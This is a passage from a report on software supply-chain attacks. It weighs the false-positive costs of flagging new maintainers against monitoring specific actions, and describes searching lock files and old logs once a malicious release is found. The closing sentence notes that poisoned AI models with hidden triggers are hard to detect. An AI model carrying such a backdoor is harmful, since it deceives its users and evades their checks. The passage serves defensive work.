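Researchers have drawn signals from XZ's history, such as merging without review. Tanaka and colleagues also cite a method by Gonzalez and others that searches commit logs and project data for anomalies. False accusations would harm innocent maintainers. In the earlier example of 100,000 new maintainers, one of them an attacker, a signal flagged about 1,000 innocent people. If a reviewer spent one working day on each, the review would take more than four years. Each person flagged would have about a 0.1% chance of being the attacker, which is far too low to justify a public warning or a loss of publishing rights.

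The reviewer would also often reach no clear conclusion, since Jia Tan's history looked much like that of a keen volunteer. Meanwhile, the person flagged might quit, and the project might lose someone who was doing most of its work. If only 5% of the people flagged quit in response, open-source projects would lose 50 maintainers for each attacker they might catch. Volunteers already receive many automated messages. Tanaka and colleagues cite research on one update bot which found that a large share of its notifications needed attention but brought no corresponding benefit.

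Monitoring specific actions is fairer and easier. CloudSEK recommends an alert when someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In the dforge-mcp attack, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish by itself. PyPI checks whether the domains behind maintainers' email addresses have expired, because a stranger could buy an expired domain and reset the maintainer's password. According to Willison, PyPI withdrew its approval of more than 1,800 addresses in about two months of 2025 without accusing anyone.

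A registry could likewise use weak signals about a newcomer to decide where to apply other safeguards, such as comparing the project's next release with its source code. At worst, an honest newcomer would face a short delay. Requiring approval from a second maintainer would also help, but a project like XZ may have no second maintainer, or the second maintainer might be the attacker.

### New indicators and old logs

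When someone discovers a malicious version, other organisations have to learn of it and then search their past records. PyPI's quarantine stops new downloads but does not warn earlier users. PyPI's advisory on LiteLLM, which could warn them, appeared in the public OSV database at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, about three hours after the quarantine, according to a copy on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). PyPI changed the advisory again that evening, so a company that searched its records only once could have used incomplete information.

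Some discoveries take longer to reach the databases. When CloudSEK published its report on dforge-mcp, 11 days after the attack, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory. GitHub's firewall blocks known malware by checking GitHub's database, so that check would have missed the package. A company that read the report could have acted immediately.

The search takes several steps, each using the result of the previous one. Suppose the insurer in the opening example learns that a release of its text-extraction package is malicious. It searches its build records for that version and finds the night it was installed. It then lists the credentials that the pipeline could read that night and searches the storage logs for every later use of them. This reveals the strange login and the altered training file.

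Lock files are a useful starting point because they list the exact versions a project installs, with checksums, and developers usually store them with the source code, so old copies remain available for years. CloudSEK advises treating any lock file that lists the malicious version of dforge-mcp as an indicator in itself. The malware deleted its final program from disk while running, so a search for that file could find nothing on an infected machine. A lock file shows only that a project selected the version, so someone still has to check whether the malware ran.

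Companies should repeat these searches automatically, because the decisive indicator may not be known until long after the attack. Amazon found typo-crypto at least a year after its release. Searching again takes little effort if the records still exist, which CISA's logging guidance and the federal rules described earlier help ensure. But a wide search through old logs can produce false matches. An internet address rented by an attacker may have belonged to a harmless company six months earlier, so each indicator needs the dates when it was valid.

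Information sharing could have prevented part of the Trivy–LiteLLM campaign, because LiteLLM had four days to act on Aqua's notice and replace its PyPI token. For SolarWinds, XZ and Axios, the decisive indicators became public only after the malicious releases had reached users, so searching for them could identify victims but not protect the first ones. A poisoned model is even harder to find this way, because its users would need to know the trigger phrase or the poisoned document to search for, and perhaps only the attacker knows either.
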